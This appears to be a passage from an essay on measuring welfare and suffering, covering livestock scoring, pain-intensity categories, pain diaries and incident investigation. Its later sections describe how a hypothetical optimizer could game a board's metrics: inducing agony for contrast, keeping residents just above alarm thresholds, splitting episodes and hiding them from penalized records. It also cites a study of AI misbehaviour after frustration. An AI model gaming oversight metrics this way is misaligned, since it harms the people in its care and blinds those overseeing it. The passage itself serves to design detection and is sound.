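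The last step assigns the herd to a class. An "excellent" herd must score above 55 on all four principles and above 80 on two of them. An "enhanced" herd must score above 20 on all four and above 55 on two, and an "acceptable" herd must score above 10 on all four and above 20 on three. Any other herd is "unacceptable", which the protocol calls "not classified".

In *Overall assessment of animal welfare* (2009), Botreau, Veissier and Perny, who helped to design the system, describe the second step as "strongly limiting" compensation. The step still allows some compensation, because a fraction of every better score counts.

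### How a herd full of lame cows can pass

De Vries, Bokkers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating results of the Welfare Quality multi-criteria evaluation model*, applied the protocol to 179 Dutch dairy herds. It classed 16 as unacceptable, 85 as acceptable, 78 as enhanced and none as excellent.

One example is a herd in which 48 percent of the cows were moderately lame, 29 percent were severely lame and 57 percent had lesions or swellings. It scored 14 for absence of injuries, 65 for absence of disease and 52 for absence of pain from procedures such as dehorning. The plain average of these three scores is about 44. Combining them with a Choquet integral instead gave 26, which was still too high to put the herd in the lowest class. If the herd scored above 55 on two of the other three principles and above 20 on the third, it would even count as enhanced. In the sample, up to 25 percent of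 cows were severely lame in enhanced herds, and up to 47 percent in acceptable ones.

The scoring hid udder infections in a different way. The protocol treats a high cell count in the milk, a sign of infection, as a severe problem once it affects more than 4.5 percent of cows. The score stops falling above that threshold, so a herd with 27 percent of cows affected scores no worse on this measure than one with 5 percent. In one herd classed as "enhanced", 36 percent of cows were affected.

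De Vries and colleagues also tested what would move a herd into a higher class by replacing the value of one measure at a time with one typical of the next class up. Giving the 16 unacceptable herds enough drinkers moved 13 of them up, four of them straight to enhanced. Reducing the share of very thin cows moved 11 up, while reducing severe lameness moved only one. The comparison is a little uneven, because the typical value for severe lameness fell only from 9.3 to 5.3 percent, whereas the drinkers went from insufficient to sufficient. The herds that passed with a quarter or nearly half of their cows severely lame are stronger evidence that a combined score can hide severe lameness.

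Drinkers matter so much because the good feeding score is based on only four measures, so one bad result can lower it sharply. The good health score combines twenty. Among the Dutch herds, the middle 95 percent of feeding scores ranged from 7.5 to 100, compared with 21 to 58 for health. A principle can contribute to an unacceptable rating only if it scores 20 or below, so health almost never contributed to one.

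Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2021), in *Using Expert Elicitation to Abridge the Welfare Quality® Protocol*, cite an earlier study with a more extreme result, in which the availability and cleanliness of water predicted 88 percent of the overall classification of dairy herds. They add that lameness and mortality have a negligible effect. The 88 percent may not hold everywhere. In the Dutch sample, the best rule using only the number of drinkers is to classify a herd as "enhanced" if it has enough and "acceptable" if it does not. This rule is right for 91 of the 179 herds, hardly better than calling every herd acceptable, which is right for 85. Including cleanliness might improve the rule. The pattern at the bottom of the scale does recur in *Obtaining an animal welfare status in Norwegian dairy herds*, which reports only two herds in the lowest class, both with very low scores for thirst.

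A simpler formula can have the same problem. De Jong, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *Differences and variation in welfare performance of broiler flocks in three production systems*, scored more than 13,000 flocks of chickens raised for meat by adding eight equally weighted scores. The median flock scored 602 out of 800 in the system with the strictest welfare rules and 374 in the conventional system. Most of that gap came from three scores for how farmers kept the birds: stocking density, early feeding, and enrichment such as straw bales. On the five measures taken from the birds themselves, the medians were 396 and 331 out of 500. The total hides the fact that scratches and wounds were more common in the stricter system. It also leaves out lameness, one of the main welfare problems in these chickens, because slaughterhouses did not routinely record it. De Jong and colleagues expect that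 including it would have favoured the stricter system, whose birds grow more slowly.

### Should one more lame cow count for less?

The curve that converts lameness into a score is steep at first and then flattens. Sandøe, Forkman and colleagues question this shape in *Should the Contribution of One Additional Lame Cow Depend on How Many…* (2017). The table uses their figures for herds in which all the other cows walk normally.

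| Severely lame cows | Score if each cow counted equally | Welfare Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 48 |
| 20% | 80 | 29 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In a herd of 100, the first ten severely lame cows lower the farm's score by 52 points, the next ten by 19 and the ten after that by 8, even though lameness is no less painful for a cow when others in the herd are also lame.

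The curve can also reward the wrong actions. Suppose two farms have 100 cows each and 20 severely lame cows between them. If each farm has ten, both score 48. If one farm has all twenty, the farms score 29 and 100, so the average rises from 48 to 64.5 although no cow is better off. An optimizer that maximized the average farm score would therefore move the lame cows to one farm. It would also send a vet to a farm with ten lame cows before a farm of the same size with thirty, because curing ten cows adds 52 points at the first and only 8 at the second.

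The designers chose the curve because the experts they consulted judged farms this way, and because a steep early drop gives farmers a strong incentive to keep lameness rare. It also means that a farm with a moderate problem enters the later steps with a low score, so good results elsewhere can hide less of the problem. *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare in the Welfare Quality scheme* (Veissier, Jensen and colleagues, 2011) explains that the system treats worse-off animals as much more important than others, while still counting minor problems. But this extra weight comes from counting a severely lame cow as 7 and a moderately lame one as 2. The curve responds to how many cows are lame, so a scheme could keep the weights without it.

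Veissier and colleagues also defend combining results by criterion rather than by animal, because farmers need advice about particular problems. But the resulting score cannot show whether the problems fall on the same animals. A herd in which the same ten cows are lame, thin and infected gets the same score as one in which ten cows are lame, ten others are thin and another ten are infected.

Sandøe, a co-author of that defence, later tested with colleagues whether the system achieved its aim. They analysed how 181 animal welfare experts rated the acceptability of various levels of lameness. As the designers had claimed, the ratings followed a curve rather than a straight line. The team then compared the ratings with inspections of 44 Danish farms. On 16 of these farms, an average expert would almost certainly have called the level of lameness clearly unacceptable. Welfare Quality put one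 farm in its lowest class. Ten of the 18 farms with severe lameness reached the enhanced class, compared with 12 of the 26 without it.

The experts rated only lameness, while the class covers the whole farm, so the two could not be expected to match exactly. But a system that limited compensation as intended would have marked down more than one of the sixteen farms. The steep curve acts only in the first step, and the next two weaken its effect. Sandøe and colleagues also object that asking how *acceptable* a herd is turns a question about the cows into an ethical one, on which animal scientists have no special authority.

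### Repairing the score or splitting it

Tuyttens and colleagues tried to improve the combined score by choosing better measures. Their index uses six: severe lameness, thinness, mortality, hairless patches, lesions and high cell counts. For each measure, the index multiplies the problem's severity, as judged by experts, by how common it is in the herd. When experts scored twelve invented herds, their scores matched the index closely. With this index, clean drinkers would no longer decide a herd's class. However, a good result on one measure can still offset a bad result on another, and all herds in the worst 2.5 percent on a measure are treated alike. Tuyttens and colleagues recommend publishing the index with a list of what it cannot detect.

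Another approach is to combine fewer of the scores. *The Welfare Aggregation and Guidance (WAG) Tool* (Kubasiewicz, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) gives groups of donkeys, mules and horses separate grades for health, behaviour, nutrition, working conditions and living environment. A grade gets an asterisk if at least 15 percent of the animals had a "red" answer, meaning poor welfare, to one of the questions behind it. The asterisk is an alarm in the sense used earlier, because it prompts a closer look without changing the grade. The 15 percent threshold reflects the limited budgets of the charities that use the tool, but it allows 149 animals in a group of 1,000 to have a red answer to a question without setting off the alarm.

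### Time at each intensity

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research organisation that estimates how much animals suffer on farms, separates its results by intensity instead. It uses "pain" for any unpleasant feeling, including hunger and fear, and reports how long animals spend in each of four categories, which the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories* defines by how far the pain disrupts an animal's life:

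- **Annoying** pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time and behaves normally.
- **Hurtful** pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It still eats and moves about, but does less of what it would like to do.
- **Disabling** pain is continuously distressing, takes priority over most other behaviour and prevents most enjoyment.
- **Excruciating** pain is so extreme that an animal would not normally tolerate it even for a few seconds. Scalding is an example.

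To produce an estimate, researchers divide an experience into stages, such as the hours after a fracture and the weeks of healing. For each stage they estimate a range of durations and assign probabilities to the categories, based on behaviour, physiology, the effect of painkillers and evolutionary reasoning. If a stage lasts ten hours and the probabilities are 70 percent Disabling and 30 percent Hurtful, it adds seven hours to Disabling and three to Hurtful. They then multiply the hours in each category by the share of animals affected.

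The 70 percent probability of Disabling pain could reflect doubt about what every animal feels, or it could mean that 70 percent of the animals feel Disabling pain and the rest do not. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the available data are rarely enough to separate the two. The institute also adds up pains that occur together, so an animal with two Hurtful conditions is counted as having two hours of Hurtful pain for every hour they overlap, and the total can exceed its lifespan.

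The researchers don't combine the categories because nobody knows how much worse one is than another. In *Short agony or long ache*, Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton give the example of an animal that spends ten minutes in each category. They suppose that Excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as Disabling pain. The animal's total is then equivalent to between 1.8 and 167 hours of Disabling pain, and over 90 percent of it comes from the ten minutes of Excruciating pain. A combined score would therefore mostly reflect the analyst's guess about how much worse Excruciating pain is.

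### How much worse would Excruciating pain have to be?

Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the method to chickens. Their figures are in seconds over a bird's life, and each is the midpoint of an uncertain range. Broilers are chickens raised for meat, and breeders are their parents. Water-bath stunning uses electrified water to make birds unconscious before slaughter, but the settings that damage the meat least are less effective at making them unconscious.

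| Source of pain | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stunning, average broiler | 62 | 70 | 1 |
| Low-damage stunning, average broiler | 68 | 156 | 70 |
| Stunning, worst case (conscious until scalding) | 154 | 367 | 116 |
| Lameness, average fast-growing broiler | 805,464 | 193,068 | 0 |
| Lameness, worst case | 1,384,200 | 1,591,920 | 0 |
| Chronic hunger, fast-growing breeder | 15,014,160 | 7,056,000 | 0 |
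| Deprivation of normal behaviour, caged hen | 10,930,500 | 1,165,500 | 0 |
| Removal and transport, average cage-free hen | 41,184 | 90,180 | 2 |
| Breastbone fractures, average cage-free hen | 5,201,352 | 371,952 | 0 |

Suppose a charity can campaign against either low-damage stunning or lameness. Low-damage stunning causes the average bird 70 seconds of Excruciating pain, and lameness causes 193,068 seconds, or about 54 hours, of Disabling pain. Dividing one by the other gives a *break-even weight* of about 2,800. Someone who thinks Excruciating pain is more than 2,800 times as bad as Disabling pain should put stunning first, and anyone who thinks the ratio is lower should put lameness first. (The article's text mistakenly gives the worst-case lameness figures as those of the average bird, but its ratio of roughly 3,000 fits the table.)

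Counting Hurtful pain raises the break-even weight. If Hurtful pain were as bad as Disabling pain, the weight would be over 14,000. Including the infections and dehydration that lameness leads to, which the table leaves out, would raise it further. But the calculation assumes that a campaign could eliminate lameness. If it could prevent only half, while the other campaign brought in effective stunning, the break-even weight would be about 1,400.

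Even 1,400 is a large ratio for two neighbouring categories. On the exponential curve, the steepest of the three used earlier to convert pain ratings, a factor of 2,800 corresponds to about eight steps on a ten-point scale. Ratios this large favour the campaign against lameness, but there is little evidence for any such curve, and a person who thinks no amount of lesser pain can equal Excruciating pain would reject the calculation. That person can still use the table by reading the last column first.

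### The cost of leaving out the weights

A reader of *Short agony or long ache* objected that separate figures are hard to use. A campaigner can quote "this reform cuts suffering by half", but a reform that reduces Hurtful pain and slightly increases Annoying pain sounds like a mixed result. The reader also warned that if the researchers did not supply weights, other people would supply worse ones. The reader had already made some up for a comment and later thought a serious cost-effectiveness estimate had used them.

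The researchers replied that they found it frustrating too. They could defend their estimates of time to academics and the farming industry, but they could not yet defend any weights. They said that people would give published weights too much importance, and that the weights would damage the credibility of everything else. They offered to review a set of weights if somebody else developed one.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues maintain that separate figures can already rank most welfare problems, but their table only partly supports this. Without the two worst cases, it has seven rows and therefore 21 pairs. In eight pairs, one problem is at least as bad in every column and worse in some, so no weights are needed to rank them. Hunger in breeders, for example, is worse than caging, which is worse than breastbone fractures, which are worse than lameness. Ranking any of the other 13 pairs requires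 weighing seconds of Excruciating pain against hours of milder pain.

Ranking those 13 pairs doesn't always require an exact weight. The lowest break-even weight among them is about 1,300, for low-damage stunning against removal and transport, so anyone confident that Excruciating pain is less than 1,300 times as bad as Disabling pain can rank all seven problems. So can anyone who gives Excruciating pain absolute priority. The objection is strongest for people who have no idea whether the ratio is in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands. A combined score would give them a ranking, but it would rest on someone else's guess about the ratio.

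The researchers have also begun to add the categories together without weights, for example by reporting Disabling and Excruciating time as "intense pain". The combined figure is easier to quote, but it gives both categories equal weight. Replacing 100 seconds of Disabling pain with 70 seconds of Excruciating pain would then count as an improvement.

### The average bird

Reporting each intensity of pain separately still averages across animals. The table describes an "average flock member", which the Institute acknowledges may not match any real bird. With effective stunning, that average bird has one second of Excruciating pain. The table would show the same row if every bird had one second, or if one bird in 116 stayed conscious until the scalding tank and had 116 seconds while the other 115 had none.

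The lower the average, the more unevenly the pain may be spread across the flock. If no bird has more than 116 seconds of Excruciating pain, an average of 70 seconds means that at least 60 percent of the flock must have some, so with low-damage stunning the suffering cannot be confined to a few birds. If the average is one second, the pain could be confined to a very small share of the flock.

The Institute suggests that regulators could use these figures to set legal limits, such as a maximum number of hours of Disabling pain per bird. If a regulator set a similar limit of one second of Excruciating pain per bird and checked it against the flock average, a slaughterhouse could scald one conscious bird in every 116 and still comply. To prevent that, the regulator would also have to limit the number of birds that reach the tank conscious and require that they be counted.

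## Monitoring single episodes and tracing them to their cause

To count the birds that reach the scalding tank conscious, a slaughterhouse has to treat each one as a separate event. The village board could do the same for its residents by keeping an *episode record*, with one entry for every unbroken stretch of time that someone spends below -5. A made-up entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
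|---|---|
| Resident | Number 41 |
| Start and end | 3 March, 14:10 to 16:05 |
| Length | 115 minutes |
| Lowest point | -10 |
| Average depth below -5 | 3.8 points |
| What the optimizer did before | Cancelled an order for painkillers on 20 February |
| What followed | Two nights of bad sleep, then a week of ordinary hours rated 6 instead of 5 |

Length and depth have separate lines so that a long, shallow episode does not look like a short, deep one. The last two lines are there to help the board find the cause. They are the hardest to fill in, because nobody could have known on 20 February that the cancelled order would matter. The board would need the optimizer's whole log of decisions, not just those from the hour before the pain began.

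### Cluster headache diaries

Some people with cluster headache already keep records like this. Drescher, Khouri and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of medication in cluster headache*, analysed 13,649 attacks that 139 people reported through a website or phone app. People could record when each attack began and ended, how much it hurt, which drugs they took and at what dose, whether the drugs helped, and what they ate and drank. This detail let the researchers compare treatments attack by attack. They found that people rated injected sumatriptan as effective more often than oxygen or a zolmitriptan nasal spray.

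Drescher and colleagues acknowledge that people could leave attacks out of the diary and that it did not record when during an attack they took each drug. This makes one result hard to interpret. People rated treatment as less effective when they used both oxygen and the nasal spray than when they used oxygen alone. The spray may have made things worse, but it seems more likely that people took a second drug when the first had failed. A village board could wrongly blame the doctor in the same way if it noticed that the optimizer had sent one shortly before most of the worst episodes.

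Patients often can't identify the cause themselves. In *mBrain*, another project that recorded each headache separately, participants named no trigger for about two thirds of 35 cluster headache attacks.

Other diaries ask only for daily averages. Andrews, Kudrow and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Galcanezumab on Total Pain Burden*, used one in a trial of a preventive drug made by Eli Lilly, which sponsored the trial. Each day, patients entered the number of attacks, their average length and their average severity from 0 to 4. The researchers multiplied each day's three numbers and added up the results for the week.

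Multiplying averages can hide the worst attacks. Suppose a patient has two attacks a day, one lasting three hours and the other fifteen minutes. On Monday the long attack is very severe (4) and the short one is mild (1), which makes 3 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 12.25 severity-weighted hours. On Tuesday the long attack is mild and the short one is very severe, which makes 3 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 4. But both days have two attacks with an average length of 1.625 hours and an average severity of 2.5, so multiplying these three numbers gives about 8.1 for each day.

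Andrews and colleagues found that the drug reduced this weekly score by about 11 points more than a placebo did. At the start of the trial, severity on its own explained only 8 percent of the variation in scores between patients, compared with 33 percent for frequency and 43 percent for duration. This is partly because, on this scale, a very severe attack counts four times as much as a mild one of the same length, while a three-hour attack counts twelve times as much as a fifteen-minute one.

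### Asking about the worst pain

Hospitals that cannot record every episode can at least ask patients about their worst pain. In *Benefits of using the Brief Pain Inventory in patients with cancer pain*, one group of patients in Swedish hospitals rated their worst pain in the past day 7.4 on average, their average pain 4.9 and their current pain 4.0. Worst pain is also easier to rate consistently than average pain. In interviews for *Pain in castration-resistant prostate cancer with bone metastases*, eleven patients calculated their "average pain" as the midpoint between their worst and least pain, while six gave the level they felt most of the time. Someone whose pain was 2 all day except for one hour at 10 would answer 6 by the first method and 2 by the second.

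Fallon, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Pain Management in Cancer Center Inpatients*, tested a bedside pain chart. Whenever nurses check a patient's vital signs, they also ask the patient to rate their worst pain since the last check. If the score is 3 or more, the nurses ask where the pain is, what it feels like and what makes it better or worse, and then follow a treatment guide.

The trial took place in 19 British cancer centres. In the ten centres that the researchers assigned to use the chart, the share of patients whose worst pain fell by at least two points within a few days rose from 47.7 to 54.1 percent. In the other nine, it fell from 50.6 to 46.4 percent. The difference between these changes was 10.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 21.1, so the real benefit could be tiny. The chart did not increase opioid side effects, which critics of routine pain scoring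 had worried about, but it also did not increase the share of patients whose pain was under control.

Cancer doctors also have a name, *breakthrough pain*, for short flares of severe pain in a patient whose background pain is well controlled. According to Mercadante (2023), in *Once again... breakthrough cancer pain*, these flares last 45 minutes on average, and about two thirds of them peak within ten minutes. *Retrospective Observational Study on the Characteristics of Pain and Associated Factors* reports them in 428 of 798 patients with advanced cancer. Doctors used to respond by raising the regular dose of opioids, as if the pain were out of control all day, and this often left patients too sedated between flares. Now they can give a fast-acting drug for the flare itself.

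Mercadante adds that some patients avoid flares by moving less. Their records would contain few episodes because they had stopped getting out of bed, and a board that counted only episodes would think they were doing well.

### Adding up episodes without losing them

A board with hundreds of episode records will want a summary. Economists who study poverty have designed one that takes account of unbroken spells. Bossert, Chakravarty and d'Ambrosio (2010), in *Poverty and Time*, give each person the score

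P = (1/T) × (D₁p₁ + D₂p₂ + … + D_T p_T).

T is the number of periods, p is how poor the person is in a given period (0 if they are not poor), and D is the length of the unbroken spell that includes that period. A year of poverty in a four-year spell therefore counts four times as much as an isolated year.

One of their examples has five periods with poverty levels of 1/3, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 0. The first four form one spell, so the score is 4 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 5, or about 1.27. If the period without poverty comes second instead of last, there are two spells, lasting one period and three periods, and the score falls to about 0.82. The plain average is 0.32 in both cases.

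To apply this to suffering, let p be the depth below -5, divided by 5, as in the threshold measures described earlier. Each record in the table has 100 periods, and any period not mentioned is at 5.

| Record | Average depth | Depth weighted by spell length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods at -10, apart | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 periods at -10, together | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 periods at -6, all apart | 0.02 | 0.02 |
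| 10 periods at -6, together | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 100 periods at -10 | 1 | 100 |

Unlike most of the earlier measures, this one distinguishes the village where everyone is Spiked from the one where two people are always in agony. If each resident's two bad periods are consecutive, the first village averages 0.04 per person and the second averages 2, although both contain the same ratings. The averages differ only because Bossert and colleagues score each person's whole history before averaging across people, which keeps track of who stayed poor.

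Bossert and colleagues applied the weights to income data from EU countries for 1994 to 2001. When they counted only time in poverty, weighting by spell length improved Spain's ranking by three places.

They justify the weights by arguing that the harm from poverty accumulates. Long spells can leave people with less motivation, worse health and fewer assets, which makes poverty harder to escape. The harm from pain may also accumulate, which is one reason to doubt the separability axiom behind the time integral.

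But the weights make length matter much more than depth. An episode of L periods at depth p adds L²p/T to the score, so doubling its length quadruples its contribution, while doubling its depth only doubles it. Ten periods at -6 therefore score five times as much as two at -10. Bossert and colleagues also calculate their index with squared poverty gaps, which gives depth more weight. With squared depths, the two records tie at 0.04. Ten minutes of torture may do more lasting damage than a week of moderate pain, but how to balance length against depth is a moral question that the evidence about poverty does not help to answer.

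An optimizer set to lower this score could also exploit the rule about unbroken spells. If the board measures in minutes, two hours at -10 contribute 120², or 14,400, before dividing by T. A single minute of relief in the middle splits them into spells of 60 and 59 minutes, which contribute 7,081. This roughly halves the score, though the resident hardly notices the difference. The board could prevent this by counting an episode as over only after, say, an hour above the threshold. The optimizer could still lower the score by making two residents suffer for an hour each instead of one for two hours. This would not reduce the amount of agony, though some people would consider it fairer.

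Averaging the scores across residents can again hide a few terrible histories in a large contented population. *Measuring poverty accounting for time* (2010) proposes an index that also responds to inequality between people's whole histories of poverty, which would help. A simpler solution is to give the board a monthly table of how many episodes of each length and depth occurred and how many people had them, along with the full records of the worst few. If there were three episodes at -10, the table would still show three after more contented residents moved in.

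### False alarms

The board cannot ask everyone about every minute, so suppose it uses sensors and messages to detect episodes automatically. It monitors the 100 residents for 1,000 hours each, or about six weeks, which makes 100,000 person-hours. Episodes occur in 20 of those person-hours. The detector catches 90 percent of the hours with episodes and gives a false alarm in 0.5 percent of the others.

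It therefore finds 18 of the 20 and gives about 500 false alarms (0.005 × 99,980). Only about 3.5 percent of the 518 alerts are real.

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, explain why even a good detector has this problem. They use the *likelihood ratio*, which is the alarm rate in real cases divided by the alarm rate in other cases. Here it is 90 / 0.5 = 180, which is very high by medical standards. If 1 percent of hours contained an episode, a ratio of 99 would make half of all alerts real. But only one hour in 5,000 does, so the ratio would have to be about 5,000, with false alarms in no more than 0.018 percent of ordinary hours.

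Doctors have the same difficulty predicting suicide, which is also rare. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* combines 36 cohort studies and finds that 2.8 percent of high-risk predictions came true. Fanshawe and Fazel conclude that prediction tools should support a clinician's judgement rather than replace it.

Alerts can still be worth acting on when only a low percentage of them are correct. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that this depends on what is done in response. They cite an economic analysis of a programme that offers patients a safety plan and phone calls, which found that the programme would be worth its cost even if only 0.07 percent of the people flagged would otherwise die by suicide. In the village, 518 alerts in six weeks come to about twelve a day. If each check takes ten minutes,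 that is two hours of work a day, which seems worthwhile to find 18 people in agony. But if every alert led to sedation, the village would sedate about 28 people unnecessarily for each one who needed it.

The people who answer the alerts may also stop paying attention to them. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and earlier findings that over 80 percent of alarms need no action. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that false alarms in a children's ward led nurses to ignore the monitors, change the alarm limits or turn the alarms off.

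A second check would reduce false alarms. Suppose an automatic message asks each resident whether they are in severe pain. If this check confirms 90 percent of the real episodes and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false ones, about 16 real and 25 false alerts remain, so roughly two in five are real. But the village would miss about four episodes instead of two. These figures assume that the two checks fail independently, which is doubtful because someone in too much pain to move normally may also be in too much pain to answer.

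Finding out how many episodes the detector misses is much harder. In the example, two episodes are in more than 99,000 hours without an alert. An auditor who checked 1,000 of those hours at random would have only a 2 percent chance of finding at least one. For an even chance, the auditor would have to check about 29 percent of the hours. Asking all residents once a week about their worst pain and comparing their answers with the alerts would take less work.

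### How hospitals investigate a serious event

Once the board has confirmed an episode, it has to find out why it happened. The Joint Commission, which accredits American healthcare organisations, requires them to do this for *sentinel events*. Its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines these as events that cause death, permanent harm or severe harm and do not result mainly from the natural course of the patient's illness. Severe harm counts "regardless of duration", so an organisation cannot dismiss an event because it was short. Good average results do not exempt the organisation either. It has 45 business days to analyse the causes and produce a plan to prevent a repeat.

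The policy would not cover every episode in the village. It defines severe harm as a life-threatening injury, which can include pain, so two hours of agony without an injury would probably not qualify. But some of its details would be useful to a board. Tissue damage from a type of X-ray imaging counts as a sentinel event only if staff did not optimize the procedure or departed from accepted practice. A broken needle tip does not count if the surgeon deliberately left it in the patient because removing it would be riskier, but the hospital must tell the patient and log such cases to look for patterns.

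NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolished the separate category of "Serious Incidents" and the threshold for it. NHS England argues that hospitals learn little new from investigating every case that meets a subjective definition of harm. It still requires an investigation of some events, including deaths that were probably due to problems in care. For other events, a hospital may review similar incidents together, or just record an incident if it is already working on the causes. NHS England also warns against looking for a single cause, since most incidents have several.

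This is a sensible way to use limited time when everyone is trying to avoid harm. The framework defines patient safety incidents as unintended or unexpected, and it keeps blame out of the investigation. A board that oversees an optimizer can't assume that harm was unintended, because the optimizer may have planned it. If the board treated the twentieth episode as a familiar type and only recorded it, it might miss that all twenty were part of the same plan.

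### Was the suffering a means to a higher score?

The following questions could help a board recognize instrumentally induced suffering. They come from reasoning about its definition and are not established practice. Nobody has tested them on a real optimizer.

**Did the optimizer cause the episode?** The board should compare what happened with what would have happened if the optimizer had acted differently. The optimizer caused the episode if it withheld a painkiller that would have prevented it, but not if the episode came from an illness that nobody could have prevented or treated. Where several residents are in the same situation, the board could suspend the optimizer's policy for a randomly chosen group of them and check whether that group has fewer episodes than the rest.

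**Was a gentler option available?** If the optimizer could have achieved the same result with less pain, its choice of the more painful option needs an explanation. The existence of a gentler option does not prove that the suffering was a means to something else, because that option may have required more resources.

The board can check whether the score would still rise without credit for later relief. Spiked totals 470 and Steady totals 400. If the agony caused the improvement from 4 to 5 through contrast, the board should put the other 98 periods back to 4. Spiked then totals 98 × 4 - 20 = 372, which is less than Steady. If the optimizer had instead moved money from pain relief to food and leisure, the improvement would come from that spending and the total would stay at 470. The suffering would be just as bad, but it would be a side effect of the plan and not what raised the score.

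To take away the credit for relief, the board has to know how much of the improvement is relief. Relief should fade as people get used to normal conditions again, while the benefit of better food should last longer. The board can't rely on the optimizer's estimate alone, because an optimizer that causes agony to produce relief could describe the relief as something else.

**Would the later gain survive if a painkiller removed the suffering?** This question covers cases where the gain does not come from relief. Suppose the optimizer makes late nights agonizing so that residents go to bed earlier, and they feel better because they sleep more. The extra rest is a real benefit, so the score would rise even if relief didn't count toward it. But a painkiller would remove the residents' reason to go to bed earlier, and the gain would disappear.

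**Do deprivation and relief recur in a pattern?** The timing of many episodes can show a cause that a single episode rarely can. In the acclimation model, agony lowers the total least when it comes early enough for relief to follow, so an optimizer that exploited this would avoid causing episodes just before each reporting period closed. Illnesses, by contrast, occur regardless of the board's reporting dates. If 20 unrelated episodes were equally likely to fall on any day of a 30-day period, the chance that none would fall in the last six days is 0.8^20, about 1 percent.

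The table applies these questions to the three ways of arriving at Spiked and to the hip operation.

| | Unavoidable illness | Underfunded pain relief | Agony for contrast | Hip operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer caused it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it arranged the surgery |
| Gentler option | No | Yes, at a cost | Yes | No |
| Score still rises without credit for relief | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes |
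| Gain would survive a painkiller | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected pattern | Follows the illness | Follows the budget | Leaves time for relief | Usually happens once |
| Sufferer agreed | No | No | No | Yes |

The hip patient gains because she can walk without pain. Even if one point of every later rating were relief and we subtracted it, her total would be 98 × 4 - 16 = 376, still far above the 100 she would have without surgery. She would recover just as well with a stronger painkiller, and her surgeon would give her one if it were safe. She also knew what the operation involved and could have refused it.

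Consent alone shouldn't settle the matter. Residents depend on the optimizer, so it could pressure them to agree or tell them only about the benefits. Someone independent would have to explain the plan to residents and ask for their consent.

An optimizer could also try to pass by attaching a real benefit to an unnecessary episode, for example by giving residents a better house after two hours of agony. The total would rise even without the relief. The board would catch this by asking about gentler options, since the optimizer could have provided the house without the agony.

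### Thresholds, unreliable reports and privacy

A resident whose ratings alternate between -6 and -4.9 for five periods is counted as having three short episodes, though they would probably describe it as one long one. A resident who stays at -4.9 is counted as having none. The board can avoid splitting one episode into several by starting an episode when the rating falls below -5 and ending it only when the rating has stayed above a higher level, such as -3, for some time. It should also look at the whole distribution of ratings to detect distress just above the threshold. An unusually large number of ratings at -4.9 would suggest that the optimizer is keeping residents just above the threshold rather than relieving their suffering.

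Some residents will exaggerate their suffering if an alert brings help quickly, and others will say they are fine if it brings a long investigation or a camera in the bedroom. Babies, animals and people with advanced dementia can't report at all, so the board would have to judge from their behaviour. Sensors avoid some of these problems, but someone still has to train them on cases where the level of pain is already known.

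Reports are even harder to interpret if the subjects are AI systems. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) study welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals, and leave open whether the model feels anything. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of one model, Gemma 3 27B, several indicators of frustration rose, and the model misbehaved in 65 percent of later tests, compared with 49 percent after neutral replies. But which situations looked worst depended on the indicator. After a neutral message, the frustration in the model's writing disappeared while its self-reported negative feelings stayed high, so it would be unclear when an episode had ended. Other researchers object that developers can create or suppress such indicators through ordinary training. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that the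 indicators only need to help predict behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of using them for safety, but not of treating them as a record of suffering.

Monitoring people this closely seriously intrudes on their privacy. An episode record contains someone's worst moments, their medical treatment and much of their daily routine, and in a village of 100 people, removing their name would hardly protect them. The board could see only the counts, while a small team with a duty of confidentiality reads the full records. Small counts could still let neighbours identify each other, but if the board suppressed every number below five to prevent this, a count of three people in agony would disappear from the monthly table.

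The hardest problem arises when the board rewards a low count of episodes, because the count is then a target as well as an alarm. The optimizer can lower it by preventing suffering, but also by keeping residents in bed, sedating them, discouraging them from complaining, or holding their scores at -4.9, just above the alarm threshold. The Joint Commission reduces this incentive for hospitals by not letting a sentinel event itself affect accreditation, although deliberately failing to respond to one can affect it.

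That works for hospitals partly because their staff have other reasons to avoid hurting patients. An optimizer may have no reason to prevent episodes unless it is penalized for them. One possible answer is to keep two records. The board could penalize the optimizer for episodes in one and compile the other independently, using interviews and doctors that the optimizer does not control. If the penalized count fell while the independent one stayed the same, the board would know that the optimizer had learned to keep episodes out of the first record instead of preventing them.
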